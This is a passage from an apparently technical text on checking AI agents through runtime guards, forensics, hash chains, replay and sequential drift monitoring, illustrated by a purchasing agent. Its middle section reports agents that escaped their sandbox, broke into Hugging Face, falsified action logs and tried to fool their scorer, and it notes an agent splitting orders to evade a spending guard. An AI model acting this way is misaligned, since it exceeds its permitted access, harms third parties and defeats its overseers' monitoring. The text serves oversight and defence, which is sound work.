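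If the guard rejects the purchasing agent's 6,200-euro order for the chairs without explanation, the agent may well try two orders of 3,100 euros to complete its task. If the reply names the manager who can approve the purchase, the agent can ask for approval instead. The company should also count how many purchases the agent completes correctly and within the rules, since the number of blocked orders could rise just because the agent keeps trying.

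### Blocking or asynchronous checks

A check can run asynchronously if the company can tolerate the action or can still undo it when someone responds. For example, if a supplier allows cancellations for an hour after an order is placed, the check on that order can run asynchronously during office hours, but not at night if the buyer won't see the alarm until morning.

Some actions do harm too quickly for a later check to prevent it. Once an agent has sent a supplier's bank details to a stranger, the disclosure can't be reversed, so the guard has to examine the message before it goes out. A monitor with a five-minute delay would not have saved PocketOS's database either. Reading a supplier's public catalogue, by contrast, changes nothing outside the company and rarely needs to wait for a check. The page may still contain planted instructions, which is a reason to hold any orders that follow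 until the guard has checked them.

Even when the company can undo an action, the agent may already have taken other actions based on it. Within five minutes of ordering the wrong chairs, it could have cancelled the existing order, told the office manager to expect a delivery and booked someone to remove the old furniture. Cancelling the new order would leave the other three mistakes in place.

An asynchronous monitor has time for a more thorough check. It can use a larger model, read the whole trajectory or wait four seconds for VIGIL to translate a new rule. False alarms also do less damage, because they take up a few minutes of a reviewer's time instead of holding up a legitimate order. A checker with many false alarms and misses, such as VFM on the insurance calls, is therefore easier to use in this role, provided something more reliable blocks the dangerous actions.

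The company can also delay the action while the agent moves on to its next task. The purchasing system could hold each order in an outbox for ten minutes so that a slow monitor could still stop it. This is a simple version of the suppressing monitor that Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied, and it has the same weakness: if the agent needs the supplier's confirmation number for its next step, it has to wait the full ten minutes.

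## Investigating after an incident

Some bad orders, such as the one for 400 toner cartridges instead of 40, will get past the guards. Forensic checking then has to produce findings that can survive a challenge. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) notes that the challenge may come in court, from a regulator or in a contract dispute. A developer can fix a bug on a hunch, but a company that wants the agent's vendor to pay for the toner needs evidence that the vendor can't easily dispute.

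### Four questions about one order

The investigator has to find out what happened, what caused it, who was responsible and who else was affected. Order and delivery records can show that the agent ordered 400 cartridges. To show that the misread price caused this, the investigator also needs evidence that the agent would otherwise have ordered 40. The developer who left pack size off the order form might be responsible, or the manager who let the agent spend almost 5,000 euros unsupervised, depending on what each knew and could have changed. The same fault may have affected other orders, or other companies that use the agent.

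*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) argues that different findings about an incident need different amounts of proof. On its scale, an account pieced together from an ordinary trace supports only a hypothesis. A sealed trace, which nobody can change unnoticed, supports a description of events. A claim about cause also needs a replay of the incident, and naming a responsible party needs all of this plus matching records from independent organisations. Nobody has yet built or tested the HANSARD design, and its scale may be too strict when the responsible party admits what happened.

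An investigator's access also limits what they can conclude. If the purchasing agent uses another company's model, the buyer can read the agent's logs and instructions but can't inspect the model. The model's developer can check whether a recent update changed how the model reads prices. The toner supplier has only the orders it received, so it can say little about why the agent placed them.

### What to record beforehand

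Since investigators depend on records kept earlier, *Beyond Task Success* proposes a minimum action-evidence bundle of seven records for any action with significant outside effects. The table applies the bundle to the 6,200-euro order for office chairs.

| Record | Contents for the chair order |
|---|---|
| Identity and authority | The agent's account, the employee it acted for and the limits of its authority |
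| Rule and decision | The version of the spending rule and the guard's verdict |
| State before the action | The budget, approved-supplier list and approval status at that moment |
| Proposed action | The tool, supplier, items and total |
| Outcome of the check | The manager's approval, or the reason for an exception |
| Outside effect | The purchase-order number |
| Link to the trace | The trace number and, where needed, proof that the guard ran |

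A gap in one record can make the others less useful as evidence. If the company stored an approval number without the approver's name, it can't prove that the purchase was proper, even if it was.

The bundle is a minimum, and it might not explain the toner order, because it doesn't include the supplier's page that the agent misread.

Some evidence disappears quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the model's assembled context, meaning all the input the model had when it chose an action, among the items that systems rarely save. They advise investigators to collect the most short-lived evidence first. For the purchasing agent, that means copying its context and notes before anyone restarts it.

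The company should also keep the recorder where the agent can't access it. Sardianos and colleagues propose separate recorders for model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory changes and task delegation. They treat an agent's explanation of what it did as something to investigate, not as evidence of cause.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same one. In a hash chain, the recorder computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

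$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i),$$

where $r_i$ is entry $i$, $h_i$ is its fingerprint, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two pieces of text. The table uses invented two-character fingerprints, though real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Text | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request for 40 cartridges | a3 |
| 2 | Order for 40 boxes, 4,800 euros | 7f |
| 3 | Supplier confirms the order | c9 |

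Suppose someone later changes entry 2 to "4 boxes, 480 euros" to hide the mistake. An auditor can recompute the chain:

1. Entry 1 still gives a3.
2. The altered entry 2 gives 1d instead of 7f, which exposes the change.
3. If the culprit has also replaced 7f with 1d, entry 3 now gives 52 instead of c9.
4. If the culprit has recomputed the whole chain, it is consistent again but ends in 52. The auditor can detect the change only by comparing this with a copy of c9 that the company stored somewhere else.

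Step 4 is why the company should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside party.

The chain can't show that an entry was false when it was written. If the agent writes "manager approved" when no manager did, the recorder still gives that entry a valid fingerprint.

A missing entry causes similar trouble. Sardianos and colleagues propose that each recorder number its entries, so that a deleted one leaves a gap. But an action that never passes through a recorder gets no number, so investigators can't tell from the numbering that it is missing.

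In *A2A-ForensicTrace*, Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi (2026) tested a related method on messages between agents. It arranges the fingerprints in a tree and adds a digital signature. In 120 runs with planted problems and 120 matched runs without them, it flagged all the problems and raised no false alarms, but the researchers had written its rules for the same six kinds of problem they planted. Checking a typical trace took under two thousandths of a second, so the time needed is no reason to leave traces unsealed. They say the method doesn't cover information left out before capture or a recorder that an attacker controls.

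### Replaying the order without the mistake

To test whether the misread price caused the toner order, the investigator can replay the trace with and without the misreading. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes the basic procedure, which is to keep the steps before the suspect one, replace that step and rerun everything after it. The replay needs the same model version and settings, and the recorded replies from every tool. It must also block real orders.

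Suppose the investigator leaves the misreading in place, reruns the remaining steps 20 times and gets the wrong order 18 times. With the price corrected, the wrong order appears once in 20 runs. The estimated effect of the misreading is

$$P(\text{harm}) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{step changed}) = 0.90 - 0.05 = 0.85.$$

That is good evidence that the misreading caused the order. The investigator would learn much less from rerunning the whole task from the beginning, because the agent makes this mistake on only one order in 200 and would probably read the price correctly the second time.

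Randomness can also lead an investigator to blame the wrong step. *CausalFlow* tries several replacements for a step and counts the step as responsible if any of them prevents the failure. In this example, 10 percent of reruns turn out well even with the misreading left in. If the investigator tried three replacements for a step that had nothing to do with the order, at least one run would have a 27 percent chance of succeeding by luck. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing how often the harm occurs across many runs, but its evidence comes from artificial cases with known causes.

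Rerunning the incident many times won't help if the model has changed. Sardianos and colleagues point out that a provider may update a model without notice, so the investigator may be replaying the incident with a different model. In that case, they recommend making no causal claim.

Replay is misleading when several agents could each have caused the harm. Suppose the company runs two purchasing agents that make the same mistake, and its ordering system accepts only the first toner order it receives. Agent A's order arrives first. If the investigator replays the incident without A, B's order goes through instead, and if B is removed, A's order still goes through. Each agent's estimated effect is therefore zero, although removing both would have prevented the harm.

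Sardianos and colleagues suggest holding B to what it actually did, which was to order nothing, and then removing A. No toner arrives, so A counts as a cause. They also propose a measure of how much harm disappears only when the investigator removes the agents together:

$$\rho = \frac{v(\text{all}) - \sum_a v(a)}{v(\text{all})}.$$

Here $v$ is the estimated effect of removing an agent or group. For the two purchasing agents, $\rho = (1 - 0 - 0)/1 = 1$, which means neither agent was decisive alone. Nobody has calibrated this measure, and an ordinary backup system would also score high on the simpler warning sign derived from it.

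### Finding the failing step automatically

A person can read the trace of one toner order in an afternoon, but reading the traces of several thousand failures would take too long. So researchers have built tools that use a language model to read a failed trace and identify the step that caused the failure.

Failure attribution tools are better at identifying the agent responsible for a failure than the step that caused it. The best method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identified the right agent in 72.3 percent of cases and the right step in 50.0 percent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar gap for every method it tested. An investigator who accepted the identified step without replaying it would therefore often fix the wrong step.

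*VERSE* (2026) planted single faults in agent runs that had succeeded. A model reading the traces identified the kind of fault far more reliably than its location. When the fault was a missing step, the model usually pointed to the message just after the gap, which is close enough for a person to find it. The model was more than 85 percent confident on 45 percent of the traces, and on those it was right 95 percent of the time. A company could accept those answers for a first pass and have people examine the rest.

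Planted faults can make the faulty step in a failed run too easy to find. Who&When Pro, a large test collection, contains 12,326 failed runs. Researchers made each one by planting an error in a successful run, so its cause is known, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the planted text is often easy to recognize. In two of the collection's agent systems, a simple classifier that read one step at a time picked the faulty step in 95 to 100 percent of runs. GPT-4.1 picked it in 58.8 percent of runs in one of those systems. A high score on this collection may therefore reflect skill at spotting planted text, which wouldn't help an investigator find an ordinary error such as a misread price.

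Sometimes a failure has more than one cause. In the *VERSE* experiments, two faults planted together made 81.0 percent of runs fail, more than either fault did alone. The error in the toner order also required two faults: a misread price and an order form with no field for pack size.

Better records help these tools too. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites research in which full traces, which include what each agent received, improved results by up to 76.5 percent compared with records of outputs alone.

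### The June alert at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran them without its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Their environment had no direct internet access. OpenAI published its account in August as the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

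The agents could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. In May, during training, agents began leaving notes for one another there. By 26 May, some had used Artifactory to get onto the internet, which was forbidden. Around then, an internal team noticed the notes and some of this access.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. The responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

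The service broke down on 4 July because the agents were using it heavily. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage, rebuilt it and fixed the flaws they had found. OpenAI resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance, although responders had identified it ten days earlier.

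On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and started a new message board on the rebuilt service. They first took confidential data from Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July and ran their own commands there that afternoon.

### How OpenAI connected the two incidents

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer wanting to know whether its own data was safe.

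OpenAI found the connection through a different attack. On 19 July a security tool raised an alert about agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Investigators traced the activity to an account at an outside storage service and found Hugging Face credentials among the files agents had kept there. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation, it had found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's server.

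That match is the strongest evidence in the case because the two companies had kept their records separately. It came nine days after the break-in, and OpenAI might have taken longer if the agents had not also attacked its own systems.

The investigation also found that the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had used the storage account without its owner's permission and taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

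### Six days of outside investigation

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Their evidence was a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long.

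OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After they questioned the selection, it supplied records from a broader set of agents that had used the board. To check how complete these records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the records for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the records covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Resets of the agents' environments had wiped some of the rest.

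The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading because nobody could read that much text in six days. They estimate that this cost about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 percent of the attacking agents. The reading agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often took the attackers' point of view. One described a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository without making clear that the change was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the model misled them on purpose.

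The investigators found falsified records of agents' actions in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 percent. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they acknowledge that more skillful falsification would have been harder to detect. A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, because they were already false when the system recorded them.

OpenAI's report states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This seems to conflict with the 7 percent, unless those logs differ from the transcripts that the investigators received. Neither report resolves the question, which matters to any company that relies on such logs.

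The two reports also differ on motive. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents' written reasoning supports this conclusion, and many of them already believed their tasks had no solution. But OpenAI had locked away the main model, so the investigators could not query it or replay its runs to test either explanation.

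### Was the investigation independent?

The investigation's own disclosures give grounds for doubting its independence. OpenAI defined the period it covered, supplied all the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits. Wijk and colleagues write that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

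These conditions give more reason to question what the report leaves out than what it contains. It includes findings that embarrass OpenAI, and the report states that, apart from the marked redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. But the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident, so the investigators didn't assess the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. That decision probably raises the most important question about human responsibility in the case.

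Agreement between the two reports is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The outside team worked from OpenAI's data, and OpenAI used the outside team's findings in its own report.

### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the written reasoning of its internal coding agents and largely left out research tests like ExploitGym. It has since extended the monitoring to training and tests of its most capable models. OpenAI claims the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

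The timing is plausible because agents started the new message board about 60 hours before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems. The monitor could have taken a day and a half to detect this, and the claim about timing would still hold. The agents were also very open about cheating in their reasoning, which this kind of monitor reads.

However, OpenAI does not explain the method behind the claim or give a false-alarm rate. It built the new monitoring after it knew what the agents had done, and a monitor that detects a known incident may still miss the next one. A fair test would mix incidents the monitor's developers had not seen with many harmless runs.

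An early alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the responders correctly identified what the agents were doing, but the staff then let the test continue.

OpenAI's new procedure deals with this more directly than the monitor does. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor flags something. For the most serious alerts, if staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June would have had to stop the run unless they could show that it was harmless.

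The rule could be hard to follow if false alarms are common. If the monitor wrongly raised a serious alert on 0.1 percent of the 20,000 harmless runs in a test, staff would have 20 alerts to clear, each within half an hour. They might then pause a lot of legitimate work or, more dangerously, get used to declaring alerts false.

### Causes, repairs and frequency

Both reports point to impossible tasks as a cause. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The association is strong, but hard tasks also gave agents more time to explore. OpenAI also found in the training records that it had sometimes rewarded the main model for probing systems outside its task, which is another likely cause.

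OpenAI also tested a possible repair by giving a model the instructions and software used in its coding product. The model's tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1 percent of its earlier level. The result is preliminary, and the experiment didn't replay the original incident. But it is better evidence for a repair than a correlation in the logs, because OpenAI changed the conditions and measured the difference.

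Nobody can use the case to estimate how often agents do such things. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and 700 of them joined the attack, but dividing 700 by the total would be misleading because the agents were influencing one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined. The 700 are therefore closer to a single event than to 700 separate ones. Without the message board, the number might have been close to zero.

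Investigators looked at these agents because something had gone wrong, so they can't estimate from these cases how often such failures occur. That requires searching runs that weren't chosen for their bad outcomes, as Anthropic did when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. Wijk and colleagues had no such sample, and their investigation did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

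## Checking continuously during operation

To find out how often its purchasing agent makes mistakes, the company has to collect evidence regularly, whether or not anything seems wrong.

Continuous checking means repeatedly collecting evidence on whether earlier conclusions about the agent still hold. In the spring, the company may have concluded that the agent misreads one price in 200 and that every order above 5,000 euros goes through a manager. Either conclusion could be false by autumn, even if nobody at the company has changed the agent.

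### The calendar and the change

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists places where drift can begin: users' prompts, the model, the document retrieval system, the tools, user feedback and the policy on what the model should refuse. The company makes some of these changes itself but may never hear about others.

A change in the model, a prompt, a tool, a permission or a data source should trigger a new check. The company can often run this check before the changed agent resumes work, so the detection delay can be zero. But the company has to know about the change, and a supplier that redesigns its price page is unlikely to notify customers whose agents read it.

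The company checks for everything else on a schedule. If it repeats its tests monthly, an unannounced change will go unexamined for about 15 days on average, or 150,000 actions. Weekly tests cut that to about 35,000 actions but cost roughly four times as much.

### From a dependency map to an owner

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* presents a framework for agents built by employees who aren't engineers. In one example, from the legal department of an aerospace company, somebody asked how anyone would find out that an agent had stopped working properly and who would be told, and nobody knew.

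For the purchasing agent, the framework would work like this:

1. **Dependency map.** The company lists what the agent relies on, including its model, prompts, tools, price lists, permissions and schedule, and who uses its output.
2. **Readiness conditions.** It writes down what must be true before anyone relies on the agent. For example, the supplier's quote service must return a price and a pack size, and the agent must have a current owner.
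3. **Scheduled checks.** A program tests these conditions every night and after any relevant change.
4. **Diagnosis.** If the quote service stops returning pack sizes, the program classifies this as a tool failure, estimates how serious it is and suggests a repair.
5. **Routing.** The report goes to the agent's owner. Because this agent spends money, it also goes to an administrator, who can suspend ordering until the field is back.

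The prototype is a customised chatbot that reads a description of an agent and any available records. It can run repeatedly only if an outside scheduler triggers it. The researchers tried it on six scenarios, and it gave the expected answer each time. In four, it found a confirmed fault and declared the agent not ready. In the other two, it reported that the evidence was missing, which is better than passing a condition that nobody could check.

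The researchers wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers, and did not measure how often the prototype would miss faults or raise false alarms. They also point out that the checker relies on a language model and can drift like the agents it examines.

An agent that passes every readiness condition has what it needs to work. It could still be choosing an expensive supplier every time, so somebody also has to look at what it does.

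### Sampling live actions

If reviewers examine a random 2 percent of the agent's actions, they will see any particular bad action with a probability of 2 percent. The chance that they see at least one of $k$ bad actions is

$$1 - 0.98^k.$$

| Bad actions | Chance that reviewers see at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

A fault that affects 1 percent of the purchasing agent's actions produces 100 bad ones a day, so the reviewers will probably see one on the first day. If a fault occurs only once a month, they have a 22 percent chance of seeing it within a year. Reviewers may also fail to recognise a bad action they see. If this happens half the time, their chance of catching the 1 percent fault on the first day falls from the 87 percent in the table to 63 percent.

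A sample with no bad actions doesn't prove that the agent takes none. If reviewers check 6,000 actions in a month and find no bad ones, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1 bad action in 2,000, which is five a day for an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day.

The company can improve its chances by reviewing every payment to a new supplier and only 1 percent of everything else. To estimate the overall rate of bad actions, it must then count each ordinary action in the sample 100 times. Otherwise, the risky payments will make the agent look worse than it is.

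Language models do much of this reviewing. According to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), the most common way to watch for drift is to score a system's outputs, often with a model as the judge. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) used a cheap judge to score every item and a strong judge to score a sample. The cheap judge cost an eighth as much per item. When the strong judge scored 30 percent of the items, the monitor cost 43 percent as much as having the strong judge score everything, and it found a simulated decline in 72 percent of runs.

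That decline affected only one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics missed it at all three sampling rates tested, because good results on the other topics hid it. The purchasing company should therefore track foreign-currency orders separately if it suspects the agent handles them differently. Collecting many runs also lets the company test requirements that no single run can violate, such as ranking comparable suppliers alike.

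### Why frequent looks cause false alarms

A conventional statistical test at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time if someone runs it once. A dashboard makes it easy to run the test every morning, and each run is another chance for random variation to trigger a false alarm. If the company tests all its data so far after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent. That chance keeps rising with further tests and eventually approaches certainty.

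Li evaluated a test that compares a model's scores with human scores over a moving window and runs again after every new observation. Li describes this as the usual practice in industry. The test raised a false alarm on 75 percent of the streams in which nothing had changed.

If the company checks only once a quarter, it might learn about a serious decline three months late. Sequential tests let it check as often as it likes, because their alarm level accounts for any number of checks.

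### Testing by betting

One kind of sequential test works like a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of the gambler ever reaching 20 euros to 1 in 20. The company can therefore check the gambler's fortune as often as it likes and raise an alarm at 20 euros, with at most a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false one.

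*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) applies this method to deployed models whose errors may exceed an agreed limit. Well-chosen bets accumulate evidence faster than simply adding up the errors.

A confidence sequence turns the same kind of evidence into a range for the violation rate. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval is reliable for one look planned in advance. With a confidence sequence, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every range the company ever calculates will contain the true rate, as long as that rate stays the same. At any moment, the range consists of the rates against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 euros. The company can raise the alarm when the whole range lies above the rate it accepts. At any single look, the range is wider than an ordinary confidence interval would be.

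Testing each category separately again increases the overall chance of a false alarm, since any of the tests can raise one. Li divides the permitted 5 percent chance of a false alarm among the tests, so with ten categories each gambler would have to reach 200 euros.

### A violation rate that doubles

Suppose the purchasing agent leaves out a required cost code on 1 percent of its actions, and the company accepts this. After a model update, the rate rises to 2 percent. Reviewers examine 200 actions a day, and the gambler's fortune changes after each one:

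- If the code is missing, multiply the fortune by $0.02/0.01 = 2$.
- If the code is there, multiply it by $0.98/0.99$, a loss of about 1 percent.

These are the likelihood ratios of a 2 percent rate against a 1 percent rate. If the rate is still 1 percent, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. If it has risen to 2 percent, the logarithm of the fortune grows on average by

$$0.02\ln 2 + 0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.99} \approx 0.0039$$

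per reviewed action. Reaching 20 euros requires a rise of $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, which takes about 770 reviews. The expected number is closer to 830, because the last doubling usually carries the fortune past 20. At 200 reviews a day, the alarm comes after about four days.

That calculation assumes the gambler starts betting on the day of the update. A gambler who started a month and 6,000 reviews earlier would typically have less than a hundred-millionth of a euro left by then, because the fortune tends to shrink while the rate is 1 percent. Winning back the loss would take another 24 days. A long clean record therefore makes this simple test slower to detect a change.

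The usual fix is to top the fortune up to 1 euro whenever it falls below that. This method, called CUSUM, dates from the 1950s. Because the gambler can now receive new stakes indefinitely, a false alarm will happen eventually, and the company has to decide how often it can tolerate one. The table gives approximate figures for this example, assuming the fortune is at 1 euro when the rate changes.

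| Actions reviewed | Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Expected detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 euros | 34 days | 3 days |
| 2% | 200 euros | 13 months | 6 days |
| All | 10,000 euros | 13 months | 5 hours |

In six days the agent will leave out about 1,160 cost codes, half of them because of the update. That is tolerable for cost codes, but if the agent were sending payments to the wrong account, the company would want every action reviewed, which in practice means an automatic check.

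The bets in this example suit a rise to 2 percent. If the rate rose only to 1.4 percent, the fortune would still tend to shrink, and the alarm might take months. The monitors in *Who Drifted* and *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* can adjust their bets as results come in, provided each bet is fixed before its outcome is known.

The starting rate may also be wrong. If the agent had been leaving out 1.5 percent of codes all along, the fortune would grow even though nothing had changed. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a similar limitation in a betting test that monitors an agent's progress within a single task. When the test has to estimate normal scores from a sample, its exact guarantee becomes a weaker one that holds only with high probability.

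### When the judge changes

An alarm may also mean that the judge has changed. If an update from its developer makes the judge stricter, the purchasing agent's scores will fall even though its orders are as good as before. The company might then undo a harmless update to the agent.

Li separates the two causes by having the current judge regularly score a fixed set of items that people have already scored. The set doesn't include the agent's new work, so if the judge's scores on it change, the judge must have changed. For the purchasing agent, the set could be 200 old orders that experienced buyers have rated.

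The method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs with a real change of model version. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. It was right in all 240 runs of a repeat with text summaries, where the stricter instructions shifted the scores more. The monitor cost 64 percent as much as having the strong judge score everything, or 21 percent in a less sensitive setting.

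When both alarms go off within a set window, the method attributes both to a change in the judge, because such a change makes the other alarm unreliable. If the agent also got worse that week, the company would have to fix the judge before it could find out.

### Approvals that outlive the approved version

Statistical monitoring detects a change only after it has affected the agent's work. The company can catch some changes earlier by comparing what the agent is about to load with what somebody approved.

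An approval applies only to the version that the reviewer examined. An agent usually asks for a skill by name, so if someone has edited the file since the review, the agent receives the edited instructions under the old approval. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called SIGIL, designed to prevent this. When reviewers approve a skill, SIGIL stores its fingerprint and list of permissions in a registry that nobody can alter unnoticed. Every skill must then pass through a loader, which refuses any version that doesn't match the registry and checks the permissions of those that do.

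To test this, the researchers tampered with each of 50 clean skills in five ways. The loader blocked all 250 altered copies, as a fingerprint comparison should. The more informative test was to submit the same copies openly as new versions. The review process rejected 95.1 percent of them. The rest, about one in 20, would have received valid approvals, and the loader would have let them through.

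Loading a skill took between 51.7 and 157.6 milliseconds on average, depending on the type of registry. Almost all of that time was spent querying the registry, since the local check took less than half a millisecond. If the purchasing agent loaded one skill for each of its roughly 670 tasks a day, it would wait less than two minutes a day, so the delay is a poor reason to leave this gap open.

The old version of a skill stays available while a new one is under review, so a correction doesn't interrupt the agent's work.

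A matching fingerprint doesn't show that an approval is still justified. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that an approved skill may become risky as attackers find new methods, and they leave the timing of later reviews to the people who govern the registry. An approval should therefore expire after a set time, like a certificate issued after testing, even if the approved file never changes.

### Permissions that depend on current evidence

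Finding out that an approval has lapsed does little good if the agent keeps its old permissions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes recalculating an agent's permissions whenever the evidence behind them changes. The owner sets a limit on the agent's authority, and within that limit the agent gets only as much as the current evidence supports.

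The proposal distinguishes valid evidence from applicable evidence. Suppose the company tested the purchasing agent on quotes in euros and a supplier starts quoting in dollars. The test results are still valid, but they no longer apply to the agent's work. A policy could lower the agent's spending limit from 5,000 euros to 500 until it passes a test with dollar quotes.

Shajari tested a prototype on a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. The owner's ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the evidence at first supported orders of up to $10,000. When the simulated market entered conditions that the agent's tests had not covered, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose orders, not place them. When the market returned to normal, the agent regained its earlier permissions. A more risk-tolerant policy, given the same evidence, allowed orders of up to $5,000 and let the agent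 keep trading. Changing the colours of a dashboard had no effect on the agent's permissions.

Actions already under way need separate treatment. Shajari cites a warning from OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, that a purchasing agent may continue a workflow under its original approval after someone lowers the spending limit. The prototype gives each set of permissions a number and attaches it to every authorised action. In the test, it rejected an order with an outdated number before the order reached the broker. With a real broker, the permissions could still change after the final check but before the broker accepts the order.

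All of this depends on somebody noticing the change. If nobody tells the system that the supplier now quotes in dollars, the limit stays at 5,000 euros.

The main objection is that stale or noisy evidence would stop useful work. If the agent's test results expire on a Friday and the only tester is on holiday, the agent loses permissions on Monday although nothing is wrong with it. Noise could stop much more work. Suppose ten independent monitors each raise a false alarm about every 34 days, as in the first row of the table above, and each alarm restricts the agent for two days while someone investigates. The agent would be under some restriction about 44 percent of the time. Raising the alarm level to 200 euros would cut this to about 5 percent, but a real doubling of the violation rate would then take six days to detect instead of three.

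An attacker could exploit the same weakness by producing apparently bad evidence to keep an agent from working, which Shajari calls an authority-denial attack. For example, a supplier who had lost a contract might plant text in its quotes that sets off the purchasing agent's monitors. Shajari suggests requiring a second source before acting on ambiguous evidence, and restricting the agent at once after a confirmed integrity failure. The study did not test these defences or measure how much legitimate work an agent would lose when its evidence is noisy.

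The objection is much stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. A skill whose fingerprint doesn't match is almost certainly not the approved one, so blocking it automatically will rarely stop legitimate work. A small rise in a judge's estimate of bad orders could have several causes, including a change in the judge. Until someone has measured how much harm false alarms do, it is better to use that kind of evidence to call in a reviewer, or at most to lower the spending limit to a level that still lets the agent buy toner.

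## How the question decides when to check

A company would do better to start with what it wants to know about its agent than with a tool. The question determines which mode of checking can answer it, and the mode then narrows the choice of tools. A company that starts with a newly bought runtime guard will be tempted to load it with every rule in the purchasing handbook, including rules that no guard can judge.

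### Five questions

Suppose the company worries that its purchasing agent overspends. The company could be asking any of five questions, and each belongs to a different mode of checking.

| Question | Mode | Applied to overspending | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it ever do this? | Design-time | Can the agent place an order above 5,000 euros without approval? | A proof that it can't, or a path by which it can |
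| How often will it? | Pre-deployment | How often does it order more than anyone asked for? | An estimated rate with an upper limit |
| May this action proceed now? | Runtime | Should this order for 6,200 euros go out? | Allow, deny, rewrite or escalate |
| What happened, and why? | Forensic | Why did 400 toner cartridges arrive? | An account of one event and its cause |
| Is what we established still true? | Continuous | Does it still choose the best quote as often as it did in the spring? | An alarm, or a range for the current rate |

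The wrong mode of checking can give an answer that looks convincing. Three thousand clean trials don't show that the agent can never order without approval, because it may be able to bypass the manager only when a supplier runs out of stock, and none did during the trials. A proof that every large order goes through a manager doesn't show how often the agent will buy too much toner for 4,800 euros. If the guard blocked 20 orders last month and 40 this month, the agent may have got worse, or it may have handled twice as many requests.

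The company should usually ask "Can it ever do this?" first. If the agent cannot cancel contracts, nobody needs to estimate how often it will cancel one by mistake.

### A placement test for requirements

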